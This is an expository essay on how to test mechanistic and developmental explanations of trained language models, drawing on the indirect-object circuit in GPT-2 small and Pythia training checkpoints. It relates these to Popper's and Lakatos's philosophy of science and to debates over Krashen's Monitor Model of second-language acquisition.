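# Testing explanations of what a trained AI model has learned

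## What mechanistic and developmental explanations claim

Modern AI models acquire their abilities through training. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers therefore study a trained model somewhat as biologists study an organism, and they explain its abilities in two ways. A *mechanistic explanation* describes which internal parts of the model produce a behaviour, and by what steps. A *developmental explanation* describes how and why training produced that behaviour or those internal parts. Both are conjectures that can look just as convincing when they are wrong.

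### Networks and their training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. A language model is a neural network that takes text, split into *tokens* (words or parts of words), and computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that might come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Most current language models are transformers, which work in layers. Each position in the text has a running list of numbers, and each layer reads from these lists and adds to them. *Attention heads* carry information between positions. A head computes how much to read from each earlier position, then writes a transformed version of what it read into the current one. Other components, called multi-layer perceptrons, work on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu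 and colleagues, 2026), associates them with transforming information and retrieving facts. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A network's *activations* are the numbers its parts produce while it processes an input. They vary with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed once training ends.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs the network on a batch of text and computes a *loss*, a number that is low when the network gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI published for studies of this kind, each went through 143,000 such steps at about 2.1 million tokens a step. EleutherAI released 154 *checkpoints* of each model,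 which are copies saved at different points in its training.

The starting weights and the order of the training text are chosen at random, and a number called the *seed* fixes these choices. Runs that differ only in seed are repetitions of one experiment. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that comparing such runs already involves deciding what needs explaining, because anyone who averages over seeds is treating the details of a single run as noise.

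### One sentence, two explanations

Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", as an English speaker would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made this task, called indirect object identification, one of the most thoroughly studied examples in the field. The paper tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names. In more than 99 per cent of them, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. Indirect object identification is an example of a *capability*, which here means something a trained model can do, specified by a task and a range of inputs.

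The mechanistic explanation starts from a procedure: find the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues assigned these steps to particular attention heads. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* read from the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up this signal at the end of the sentence and reduce later heads' attention to both mentions of John. *Name mover heads* then read mostly from "Mary" and raise its logit. The whole *circuit*, the subset of components that carries out the task, has 26 heads, including those in four supporting classes.

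To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average taken over similar sentences containing three different names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. The circuit alone preserved 87 per cent of the original gap between the two names. It therefore does well on *faithfulness*, which is how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

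But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the gap shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found discrepancies as large as 87 per cent of the original gap (matching the earlier figure by coincidence). So the 26 heads can produce most of the gap on these sentences, but the circuit is an incomplete account of how the full network produces it.

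None of this explains how the heads arose. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for them in Pythia models of several sizes. Name mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as or just before the models began to get the sentences right. The researchers inferred from this timing that the heads were responsible for the new ability.

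Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, have since found that the ability can dip during training. At step 2,000, a Pythia model with 160 million weights favoured the correct name only 32 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. The dip recurred in all nine further runs, which varied the seed, the data order or the starting weights.

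Dahiya and Blondin's developmental explanation is that two computations form at different times. Early in training, a set of heads copies the repeated name towards the output. The head that suppresses this name in the finished model develops later. It directs less than one per cent of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000 and about 85 per cent at step 3,000. To test the explanation, they transplanted only that head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. The average gap between the names went from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35 per cent of the way to its final value. In two larger models, the same transplant moved the gap 68 and 41 per cent of the way.

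That is good evidence about when the suppressing head formed and what difference it made, but it doesn't show why copying comes first. Dahiya and Blondin say that suppression may be of no use until there is a copied name to suppress, or that the order may come from the training text. They note that separating these possibilities would require changing the data or intervening during training.

(The mechanisms in the two model families also differ somewhat. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the attention of other heads, whereas the Pythia head lowers the repeated name's logit directly. Tigges and colleagues found that heads of this second sort help the Pythia models, although similar heads in GPT-2 small reduce the score of the correct name.)

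A researcher could describe a finished model's circuit perfectly and still be wrong about its history, because the finished model is a poor record of how it developed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that has already occurred once in the text, through the training of three models that each use about a billion weights to process a token. The heads in the circuit when it first formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third. However, Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm stayed the same after individual heads had changed. The claim that particular heads formed early is therefore separate from the claim that the algorithm did, and either could be true without the other.

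Studying a model's training history can also correct a mechanistic interpretation. Biderman and colleagues cite the example of neurons that respond to only one class of output. Later work showed that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training, though they had seemed like natural units for explaining a network.

### What the tools do to the network

A *probe* leaves the network as it is. It is a small model that a researcher trains to read some property from the activations, for instance whether the current name has occurred before. A *sparse autoencoder* also works on activations from outside: it is a second network, trained to rewrite them as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each entry corresponds to a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents. (Sparse autoencoders also yield plausible features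 on networks with random weights, which is one reason for caution.)

*Interventions* change something to see the effect. An *ablation* removes a component or replaces its output with an uninformative value, as in the test of the 26 heads. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the network on one sentence but replaces some of its activations with those from another, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". If the swapped-in activations carry information about which name is repeated, the network's answer should switch.

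*Comparing checkpoints* means repeating a measurement on copies of the model saved at different points in training. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature found at one checkpoint does not automatically have a counterpart at another, and that a probe trained on one copy works less well on the next.

These tools support claims of different strength. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish three claims that people often conflate: that information is present in the activations, that the network uses it, and that a given part plays a particular role in using it. A successful probe establishes only that the information is present. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that a probe could read the property under study from the earliest checkpoint at every model size, but pushing the activations along the direction the probe had read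 had almost no effect on behaviour in nearly every case, and early in training it was sometimes counterproductive.

If ablating part of a network makes it perform worse, that is evidence that the network uses that part, but several explanations of what the part does may fit the same result. The rest of the network may also compensate for the loss, as happened with the name mover heads.

### Why reading every weight does not settle the matter

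Explaining what a trained model has learned is difficult, even though researchers have more complete access to the model than any biologist has to an organism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input, and can alter the network at any point with any precision.

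But a list of numbers does not by itself explain a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers must posit both to make sense of what they observe. It is also unclear how to divide a network into parts. According to Sharkey and colleagues, single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to stretch across layers. Researchers have to choose a division, conjecture what each part does, and then test the conjecture. If the test fails, either the conjecture or the division may be wrong.

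One explanation that avoids this problem is a list of every operation the network performs, in order. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that such a list is accurate, precise and open to refutation. It is still a poor explanation, because it is no simpler than the network it describes. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the detail, and choosing what to leave out can introduce errors.

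Wang and colleagues, for example, found that the heads they called "name movers" put a little over half of their attention on the correct name. They also estimated what each head would write if it read from only one name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with below 20 per cent for an average head. "This head moves names" is a reasonable summary of those results, but it is a broader claim than they support because, as Tigges and colleagues noted, nobody had characterised what such heads do across ordinary text as of 2024.

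### Questions to ask of an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as requiring explanations that are open to refutation. Biderman and colleagues take a longer list of standards from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, including accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity. A reader can apply such standards to a particular explanation by asking a few questions. The sentence about Mary and John shows why each question matters.

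If GPT-2 small still chose "Mary" after a researcher removed all information about the repetition, that would count against the three-step recipe.

An explanation can be worded so loosely that it covers more than one mechanism. For example, "the network suppresses the repeated name" could mean that the network turns attention away from "John" or that it lowers the logit for "John". Formal measures of agreement between an algorithm and a network exist partly to remove this ambiguity.

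An explanation is more credible when it agrees with other evidence, including results from other seeds and methods and what researchers already know about the model. The dip in the Pythia models would be much weaker evidence if it had appeared in only one of ten runs.

Rival explanations can fit ordinary inputs equally well. The S-inhibition heads might pass on the name to avoid or the position of its first mention, and on ordinary sentences either would lead to "Mary". Wang and colleagues therefore had to construct inputs on which the two signals conflicted. They found that the heads send both, and that position has the larger effect.

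If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting repetition, a second "Mary" should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. These results match the prediction, though the researchers concede that with enough effort someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

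## What makes an explanation falsifiable

Wang and colleagues could have been wrong when they predicted that a second "Mary" would mislead GPT-2 small. An explanation is *falsifiable* if it rules out some possible observation. The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, used falsifiability to distinguish empirical science from other kinds of claim. By his criterion, the forecast that it will rain tomorrow is scientific because a dry day would refute it, but the forecast that it will either rain or not rain isn't, because it is consistent with any weather.

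### Claims that something exists

Popper's criterion rests on the fact that a false prediction disproves the theory that implies it, while a true prediction doesn't prove the theory. For example, a single white raven disproves the claim that all ravens are black, which no number of black ravens can prove. Popper therefore compares laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that there are no perpetual motion machines.

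By contrast, a claim that something exists can be verified but not falsified. One white raven would prove that white ravens exist, but no observation could contradict the claim, because nobody can search all of space and time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, this was one reason Popper rejected the rival view that a claim is scientific if observation could verify it, a view that would make "unicorns exist" a scientific claim.

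"Somewhere in this network there is a circuit that does X" has the same form. A researcher who fails to find the circuit may have looked in the wrong place or used the wrong tool.

Popper objects only to existence claims that stand alone. As he tells the story of hafnium, element 72, all attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. On its own, the claim "some head suppresses the repeated name" is similarly untestable. It becomes testable once a researcher adds that the head attends to the second "John" and that removing the head will raise John's logit.

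### Searching a finite network

A network, unlike the universe, has a finite number of parts. Popper treats claims about finite classes separately. For example, someone could in principle check that no living person is taller than eight feet by measuring everyone. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> possible sets of heads. A complete search would settle whether any set does X, but nobody could carry it out.

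Without a limit on how many heads the set can include, the claim that some set of heads performs a task is trivially true of any network that can perform the task. This is because the full set of 144 heads is one of the candidates, and it does whatever the network does.

A limit on size helps with both problems. GPT-2 small has 497,784 sets of one, two or three heads, and a program could test them all. It has roughly 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> sets of 26, so researchers looking for larger circuits have to use shortcuts, and a shortcut's failure to find a circuit does not refute the claim that one exists. The claim also needs a threshold for faithfulness, a rule for replacing the other heads' outputs, and a range of inputs. "Any text" is far too wide because the model accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10<sup>4,800</sup> texts.

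With these limits, the claim might be that some set of at most three heads preserves at least 80 per cent of the gap between the names when every other head's output is replaced by its average. The claim would cover sentences made from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and a fixed list of names. An exhaustive search could refute it. The corresponding claim for 26 heads is already proved, because Wang and colleagues' circuit preserved 87 per cent of the gap and an existence claim needs only one instance. But this doesn't show that the network relies on those 26 heads, since another set might also pass.

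A network's activations have infinitely many directions, so they can't all be tested one by one. But mathematics can sometimes replace the search. For example, the least-squares formula gives the linear probe with the smallest squared error on a given dataset. If that error is large, every other linear probe has a squared error at least as large on the same data.

Developmental explanations often claim that something happened at some point in training, such as "at some stage of training, the model solved this task differently". Saved checkpoints may not be able to refute such a claim, because a short-lived stage could fall between two of them. The Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after step 1,000, so they could refute a claim that the stage came after that point and lasted at least 1,000 steps.

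### An ablation that changes nothing

Even a well-specified explanation rarely implies a prediction without *auxiliary assumptions*, such as assumptions about how the measuring method works. If the prediction fails, we can deduce that the explanation or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Popper accepts that a failed prediction counts against the explanation and its assumptions as a whole.

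Suppose a researcher believes that a certain head in GPT-2 small is responsible for much of the preference for "Mary". The researcher ablates the head, expecting the gap between the two names to shrink, but the gap hardly changes. The head may not have been responsible, but the prediction also assumed that the rest of the network would behave as before, and other heads may have compensated. Wang and colleagues saw this compensation, called *self-repair*, when they knocked out the name mover heads.

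A further measurement can separate the two possibilities. The researcher ablates the head again but holds every later component at its output from the original run, so that none can compensate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original gap was 3.5 and the first ablation left it at 3.4. If the gap now falls to 2.0, the head was directly contributing 1.5, and later components made up 1.4 of that in the first ablation. If the gap stays at 3.5, the head was making no direct contribution, and there was nothing to compensate for.

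The next step is to find where the 1.4 came from by comparing each later component's contribution with and without the head. Some of it may not come from any head, because the network rescales its running totals just before computing the logits, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. If two later heads supplied most of the difference, ablating them together with the first head should produce the drop that was missing from the first experiment.

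An S-inhibition head works by changing what the name mover heads attend to, so holding those heads fixed would block its effect and wrongly make it look irrelevant. The researcher has to let the name mover heads respond while holding everything else fixed. An explanation therefore has to specify the route by which a head acts before anyone can test it this way.

Whether the first ablation refuted the claim also depends on what "responsible" means. If it means that the network needs the head, the ablation refuted the claim, whether or not other components compensated. Appealing to self-repair can defend only the weaker claim that the intact network uses the head.

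*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a similar puzzle about neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. These neurons seemed to matter no more than others when researchers ablated neurons one at a time, but selectivity appeared mildly useful when a later study ablated many together. Leavitt and Morcos attribute the difference to redundancy.

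They also point out that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because the rest of the network was trained with those neurons present. In a separate study, they penalised networks during training for developing selective neurons. The networks largely did without them, and some performed better.

### When compensation becomes an excuse

A researcher could explain away any failed ablation by saying that other heads must have compensated. Popper's rule is that an added assumption is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable. The claim that "these two heads supplied the missing 1.4" meets this rule, because it predicts what will happen when all three heads are ablated. If ablating all three also changes nothing, and the researcher then appeals to more heads without measuring them, the new assumption is *ad hoc*, because it serves only to save the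 explanation.

The line between a good and a bad rescue of a theory is not always sharp. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the proposal that objects contract as they move, which physicists introduced after an experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. He originally wrote that the proposal had no testable consequences, but in a later note he admitted that this was a mistake and said only that it was less testable than Einstein's theory of relativity.

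Popper also concedes that nobody can tell from a theory's wording alone whether it is falsifiable. Its defenders can always change a definition or doubt the experimenter, so falsifiability depends partly on their deciding not to. In the example above, a researcher who first claims that the network needs the head, and later claims only that it uses the head, has a new hypothesis and should say so.

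Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions in the activations and that few are active at a time. Some designs also depend on the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. If a sparse autoencoder fails to find a feature, the network may lack it, or may represent it in a way that breaks one of these assumptions.

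### Lakatos's reply to Popper

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists do not abandon a good theory at the first failed prediction, and would be foolish to do so. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Astronomers could not have known in advance which proposal would succeed.

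Lakatos therefore judged *research programmes*, series of theories that share a *hard core* of assumptions. Scientists agree to keep the hard core when a prediction fails and to change the *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions around it instead. A programme is *progressive* if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. It is *degenerating* if the changes only accommodate results already known.

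In much research with sparse autoencoders, the claim that networks represent features as directions works like what Lakatos called a hard core, an assumption that researchers shield from refutation. The autoencoder's design and training data belong to the protective belt, the assumptions they revise instead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature connected with refusing requests that was found using chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text. A defender could reply that an autoencoder finds only the features that its training data brings out. This reply is progressive, in Lakatos's terms, if it correctly predicts which data will reveal the same feature in other models, and degenerating if researchers blame the data only after a feature has failed to appear.

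Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an even more basic assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. This implies that understandable explanations exist, so failing to find one would not refute the principle. They call on others to make the principle precise enough to prove or disprove, and say that a disproof should lead researchers to consider changing direction.

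A well-known weakness of Lakatos's account is that it gives no rule for when to abandon a degenerating programme, since such a programme can recover. The account is more useful for judging a line of research over several years than for deciding what one ablation has shown.

### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

Philosophers who study mechanisms distinguish between *how-possibly* explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce a behaviour, and *how-actually* explanations, which describe the parts and steps that do produce it. Carl Craver, who writes about neuroscience, places a range of more or less plausible explanations between the two.

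A short program that deletes any repeated name and prints the remaining one would match GPT-2 small on more than 99 per cent of Wang and colleagues' original sentences. The program is therefore a how-possibly explanation, but the model's outputs alone can still provide evidence against it. When the researchers added a second "Mary", both names occurred twice, so the program would have had nothing left to print. The model still favoured "Mary" in 77 per cent of cases, so it must be doing something less absolute than deleting repeated names.

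A how-actually explanation also makes claims about what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. This standard is stricter than reproducing the model's outputs, which the 87 per cent figure measured, and it makes an explanation easier to refute. For example, the explanation would be wrong if the signal that "John" has occurred before were missing from the activations where the S-inhibition heads are supposed to read it, even if every output matched.

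### What interpretability researchers have asked for

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos argued that interpretability research relied too much on intuition. Striking pictures of what a neuron responds to can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the pictures are accurate. Leavitt and Morcos showed how to improve a hypothesis in steps, starting with the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. They considered this hypothesis very weak. Nobody could refute it, because it is unclear what it would mean for these neurons not to be the foundation.

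Their next version predicts that researchers will find selective neurons. An observation could refute this, but they still rate it as weak, since some selective neurons might turn up by chance or play no part in the network's performance. A third version predicts that ablating such neurons will lower accuracy. The strong version also predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much: ablating a neuron that responds to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. It includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on directions spread across many neurons, along with the result that would favour it.

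Each step rules out more than the last, but the strong version still faces the Duhem–Quine problem. If accuracy on round objects didn't fall, redundancy could be the reason. If it fell, but not in proportion to selectivity, curve neurons might still matter.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's 2025 definition of mechanistic interpretability requires explanations to be falsifiable. It also requires them to concern the model itself (rather than a larger system built around it), refer to real entities, and trace causes step by step. When they set out the definition, Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain these other three requirements but not falsifiability. Their account of representation gives a better idea of what falsifiability could involve. On this account, activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and altering it can make the model mistake one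 input for another. An experiment could fail to support any one of these conditions.

(Falsifiability is only one of the qualities they look for: *Evaluating Explanations* also scores methods on virtues such as unifying diverse observations.)

Lee and colleagues complain that changing a feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. They conclude that researchers who want to use an explanation to repair a model need a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure.

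For the suppressing head in the Pythia models, the unit would be that head, identified by its layer and position. The predicted effect would be that transplanting its final weights into the step-2,000 model raises the gap between the names. The criterion might be that a rise of less than 0.5 in any of several repeated training runs counts against the explanation. The figure of 0.5 is arbitrary, but stating one beforehand stops a researcher from deciding afterwards that a rise of 0.1 was good enough. (A claim can meet all these conditions and still be too easy to pass, which is why the philosopher Deborah Mayo also asks for severe tests.)

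Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods. For falsifiability, they give a clear yes only to concept bottleneck models, which must make their predictions through concepts that human experts have labelled. Sparse autoencoders and probes get a "maybe", and attention maps get a no. These ratings are hard to reconcile with Popper's point that falsifiability depends on how people treat a claim. Although a picture of a head's attention refutes nothing by itself, someone could use it to form a refutable claim, such as "this head reads from the second 'John', and blocking it from doing so will change the answer".

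### Should exploratory work meet this standard?

One objection is that it is too early to state a criterion of failure before an investigation begins. Researchers often don't know what a network's parts are, and they find out by looking at examples, plotting activations and following up whatever seems odd. If they had to say in advance what would count as failure, they might never notice anything unexpected or might commit themselves to the wrong parts.

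Popper separated conceiving an idea from testing it, and meant his standards to apply only to the testing. He doubted that discovery was possible without faith in ideas that are speculative and "sometimes even quite hazy". Leavitt and Morcos likewise call intuition an indispensable first step, and say that a visualisation can be worthwhile if it suggests a hypothesis that researchers then test by other means.

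The standard applies to what a researcher concludes, and exploratory work can meet it by presenting its findings as conjectures. This matters because exploration produces false leads at a predictable rate. If a researcher checks all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with a test that wrongly flags an irrelevant head 5 per cent of the time, the test will flag about seven heads even if none of them matters. To confirm what those heads do, the researcher needs to make a prediction and then test it on new sentences, rather than reuse the ones that drew attention to the heads.

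## Criteria from the study of language acquisition

In the 1980s, researchers studying second-language learning argued over what would make a theory of acquired knowledge testable. They could record what learners said and wrote, but the knowledge behind it was a *construct*, an unobserved thing that a theory assumes exists. Much of the argument was about a theory called the Monitor Model.

In *Principles and Practice in Second Language Acquisition* (1982), the linguist Stephen Krashen endorsed a standard much like Popper's, that researchers must change a hypothesis if it makes even one wrong prediction. His critics objected that several of his own hypotheses could hardly fail a test, because he gave no way to identify the things they described.

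### The Monitor Model

The model consists of five hypotheses. According to the *acquisition–learning hypothesis*, adults develop ability in a second language in two independent ways. Acquisition is subconscious, like the way a child picks up a first language. People use the language to communicate, and correct sentences come to sound right. Learning gives people conscious knowledge of rules that they can state. Krashen also held that learned knowledge does not become acquired knowledge.

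According to the *Monitor hypothesis*, acquired knowledge produces a person's sentences, and learned knowledge can only edit them. This editor, the Monitor, works only when the speaker has time, is thinking about correctness and knows the rule.

The *natural order hypothesis* is that people acquire grammatical structures in a predictable order. Learners of English tend to master the *-ing* of "he is playing" early and the *-s* of "he lives" late.

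According to the *input hypothesis*, people move from their current competence, which Krashen calls *i*, to the next level, *i* + 1, by understanding messages that contain structures at *i* + 1. The context helps them work out the meaning. Teachers don't have to select these structures, because enough comprehensible input will contain them automatically.

Finally, the *affective filter hypothesis* is that anxiety or low motivation can stop input from having this effect.

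Krashen concluded that teachers should give students plenty of speech and reading that they can understand, with little drill and no pressure to speak early.

### McLaughlin's criteria

Thomas Vogel's review of Barry McLaughlin's *Theories of Second-Language Learning* (1987) lists the criteria that McLaughlin, a psychologist, used to judge Krashen's Monitor Model and four other approaches. A theory should define its terms precisely, have explanatory power, and be coherent, falsifiable and general. McLaughlin also looked for clear predictions. Every approach had shortcomings, but the Monitor Model failed on all five criteria. Vogel found the criticism fair, although he thought most of Krashen's advice to teachers was a step in the right direction. Success in the classroom is limited evidence for the theory behind it, because a poor theory can still lead to good advice.

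The linguist Kevin Gregg had already made many of the same objections in *Krashen's Monitor and Occam's Razor* (1984). In one of his examples, someone who sees a dog, and John with tooth marks on his arm, may understand "John was bitten by the dog" without having acquired the English passive. They also would not learn from understanding it that "I was rained" is wrong. In the input hypothesis, Krashen names a condition for acquiring a structure but does not describe the steps that lead from the meaning of a sentence to a rule.

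Gregg also found the model incoherent. Krashen calls learning one of two ways of developing competence, yet he says that most people can use what they have learned only when taking something like a grammar test.

The model was not general either, because the evidence for a natural order came mostly from a small set of word endings and function words. An order among these does not imply that relative pronouns or indirect objects have a place in it.

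Some of the evidence conflicted with Krashen's model. Krashen described parents' speech to young children as syntactically simpler than speech between adults. Gregg checked the main study Krashen relied on and found that only 30 per cent of parents' utterances to children were plain subject–verb–object statements, compared with 80 per cent between adults. Questions and commands made up 62 per cent of the speech to children and almost none of the speech between adults. Krashen also held that the affective filter grows much stronger at puberty. But as Romeo reports in *Krashen and Terrell's "Natural Approach"*, McLaughlin pointed out that adolescents often acquire languages faster than younger children.

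The clearest example of the complaint about predictions is the "silent period". Children who move to a new country often say little in its language for several months. Krashen says they are building competence by listening, and counts their silence as support for the input hypothesis. Gregg replies that the hypothesis doesn't imply a silence. Children who acquire a language by listening might still talk, badly, from the first week.

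### Acquired or learned?

Krashen and a colleague studied a Chinese speaker they called P. She wrote almost flawless English, but in conversation she occasionally left out endings such as the *-s* in "he lives". Krashen concluded that she had learned these rules without acquiring them. Gregg suggested that she had acquired them but sometimes slipped. The researchers had collected only 80 errors in three weeks, and P presumably got the same endings right much of the time.

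The model can explain whatever P does. If she uses the ending correctly in conversation, she has acquired it. If she omits it in conversation but supplies it in a grammar test, she has only learned it. If she omits it in both, she may not know the rule, or she may have failed to apply it, since Krashen says people may not fully use the Monitor even when all three conditions hold. If she gets it right in conversation and wrong in the test, she could have acquired the ending and then misapplied a half-remembered rule. Any of these explanations could be true, but P's performance is the only evidence for the kind of knowledge that is supposed to explain it.

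McLaughlin had made this objection in 1978, when he wrote that nobody could tell whether a person was going by "rule" or by "feel". Krashen did have an indirect measure. When adults were concentrating on communication, their accuracy on different endings followed roughly the same order as that of children learning English as a second language. In written grammar tests, endings that are acquired late but easy to learn, such as the *-s* of "he lives", moved up the order.

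This could have tested the Monitor hypothesis, under which the order should change whenever people have time, think about correctness and know the rules. But when students wrote compositions with plenty of time and instructions to be very careful, the Monitor seemed to have surprisingly little effect. Krashen concluded that, for most people, only a real grammar test meets all three conditions. He may have been right, but he was now using the order to decide whether the conditions held, so the same results could not also test the hypothesis.

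Gregg gives an example of how arbitrary the classification could become. One test asked people to complete "Here is a wug. Here are two of them. Here are two ...", and another gave them "Here are two (wug) ...". Krashen treated the first format as communication and the second as a focus on form. Only the first had produced the natural order. If researchers can classify a test after seeing its results, no result can count against the natural order.

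Gregg offered himself as a counterexample to the claim that learning never becomes acquisition. He had memorised Japanese past-tense forms from a chart, and within a couple of days he was making almost no mistakes, with no input except a little drill. Romeo wonders whether Gregg could have used those verbs in conversation without errors. A defender of Krashen could also say that Gregg had only become quick at monitoring himself. Without a separate measure of acquired knowledge, his experience doesn't settle the question.

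Gregg's better argument is against Krashen's claim that learned knowledge can't become acquired knowledge. If "subconscious" knowledge is by definition inaccessible to consciousness, while learned knowledge is always accessible, the claim is true only because of how Krashen uses the words. If knowledge can pass between the two states, the claim is empirical and he needs evidence for it. He showed that people sometimes acquire a rule without learning it, and sometimes learn a rule but keep breaking it. Both observations are compatible with learning becoming acquisition in other cases.

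Imprecise terms were a wider problem in the field. *In Search of Explanations for Interlanguage Phenomena* (Pennington, 1988) warned that researchers used words such as "acquisition" and "development" in different ways, and that vague reports made studies hard to repeat.

Pennington also showed that the way data are recorded can favour one explanation. Japanese learners of English often seemed to pronounce final consonants without voice, as young children do, and researchers took such findings as evidence that adults and children develop alike. She noticed that a voiceless vowel followed many of these consonants, so they were not final. A transcriber used to English would miss that vowel. Voiceless vowels are common in Japanese, so the learners may have been carrying over a habit from their first language.

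### One step beyond the learner's level

The input hypothesis has a similar problem. Gregg points out that *i* + 1 sometimes means the next structure a person will acquire and sometimes the person's whole competence at the next stage. Krashen also gives no scale for measuring *i*.

Suppose a teacher talks to a class for a term, and one student acquires the past tense while another does not. Krashen can say that the successful student received input at *i* + 1. The other student may have found the input too hard, heard too little of it, or been too anxious to benefit. Testing these possibilities requires measures of the student's level and anxiety that don't depend on whether the student later improved.

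Because Krashen says that understanding input at *i* + 1 is necessary but not sufficient for acquisition, a student who fails to progress is never a counterexample. The only counterexample would be someone who acquired a structure without understanding any input that contained it. But because Krashen distinguishes acquisition from learning, he could reply that this person had only learned the structure. Nobody had a way to show otherwise, so the input hypothesis could not be refuted.

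With a complete natural order, Krashen could have defined *i* + 1 as the next structure on the list. But he knew the order of only a few structures, and Gregg found a footnote in which Krashen allowed for several "streams" of development at once. If the streams can differ from person to person, whatever someone acquires next was next in that person's order, so the hypothesis would be true of everyone and predict nothing.

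### What survived in a testable form

In a preface to the 2009 internet edition of his book, Krashen says that later research confirmed many of its predictions, including the success of teaching based on comprehensible input, the ineffectiveness of correcting errors and the value of reading. These predictions could have failed, so confirming them provides some evidence for his theory. However, he cites his own later books for the claims about teaching and reading. Lessons rich in comprehensible input might also succeed if conscious rules or speaking practice helped a little. The results support his teaching advice more directly than his claim that there are two separate kinds of knowledge.

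In *Was Krashen right?*, Lichtman and VanPatten (2021) give a fuller defence. They accept that the Monitor Model is no longer an adequate theory, but argue that three of its ideas survive under other names.

Lichtman and VanPatten report that the linguist Bonnie Schwartz answered the charge of unfalsifiability in 1986 by arguing that the acquisition–learning distinction concerns abstract properties of the mind, so the evidence for it should be expected to be indirect. She also proposed tests, such as whether learners can correctly judge kinds of sentence they were never taught. Lichtman and VanPatten say that research on these questions mostly favours Krashen. Learners who can judge such sentences have some knowledge that did not come from taught rules, but taught rules might still become a source of the same kind of knowledge.

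Researchers now speak of *implicit* and *explicit* knowledge, and have developed ways to measure each. According to Lichtman and VanPatten, a 2005 study by Ellis showed that telling a story aloud draws mainly on implicit knowledge, while judging sentences without a time limit draws mainly on explicit knowledge. Someone who has practised a rule enough might apply it consciously but very fast, so later researchers added tests that are harder to pass this way, such as timing people as they read each part of a sentence. Other researchers ask participants how confident they are and whether they were following a rule.

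These measures make it possible to test Krashen's claim. If the claim is right, teaching people a rule should improve their untimed judgements without changing how they read sentences that break the rule. If both changed, a defender might say that the lessons had also supplied comprehensible input, but an experimenter could check this by giving another group the same sentences without teaching them the rule.

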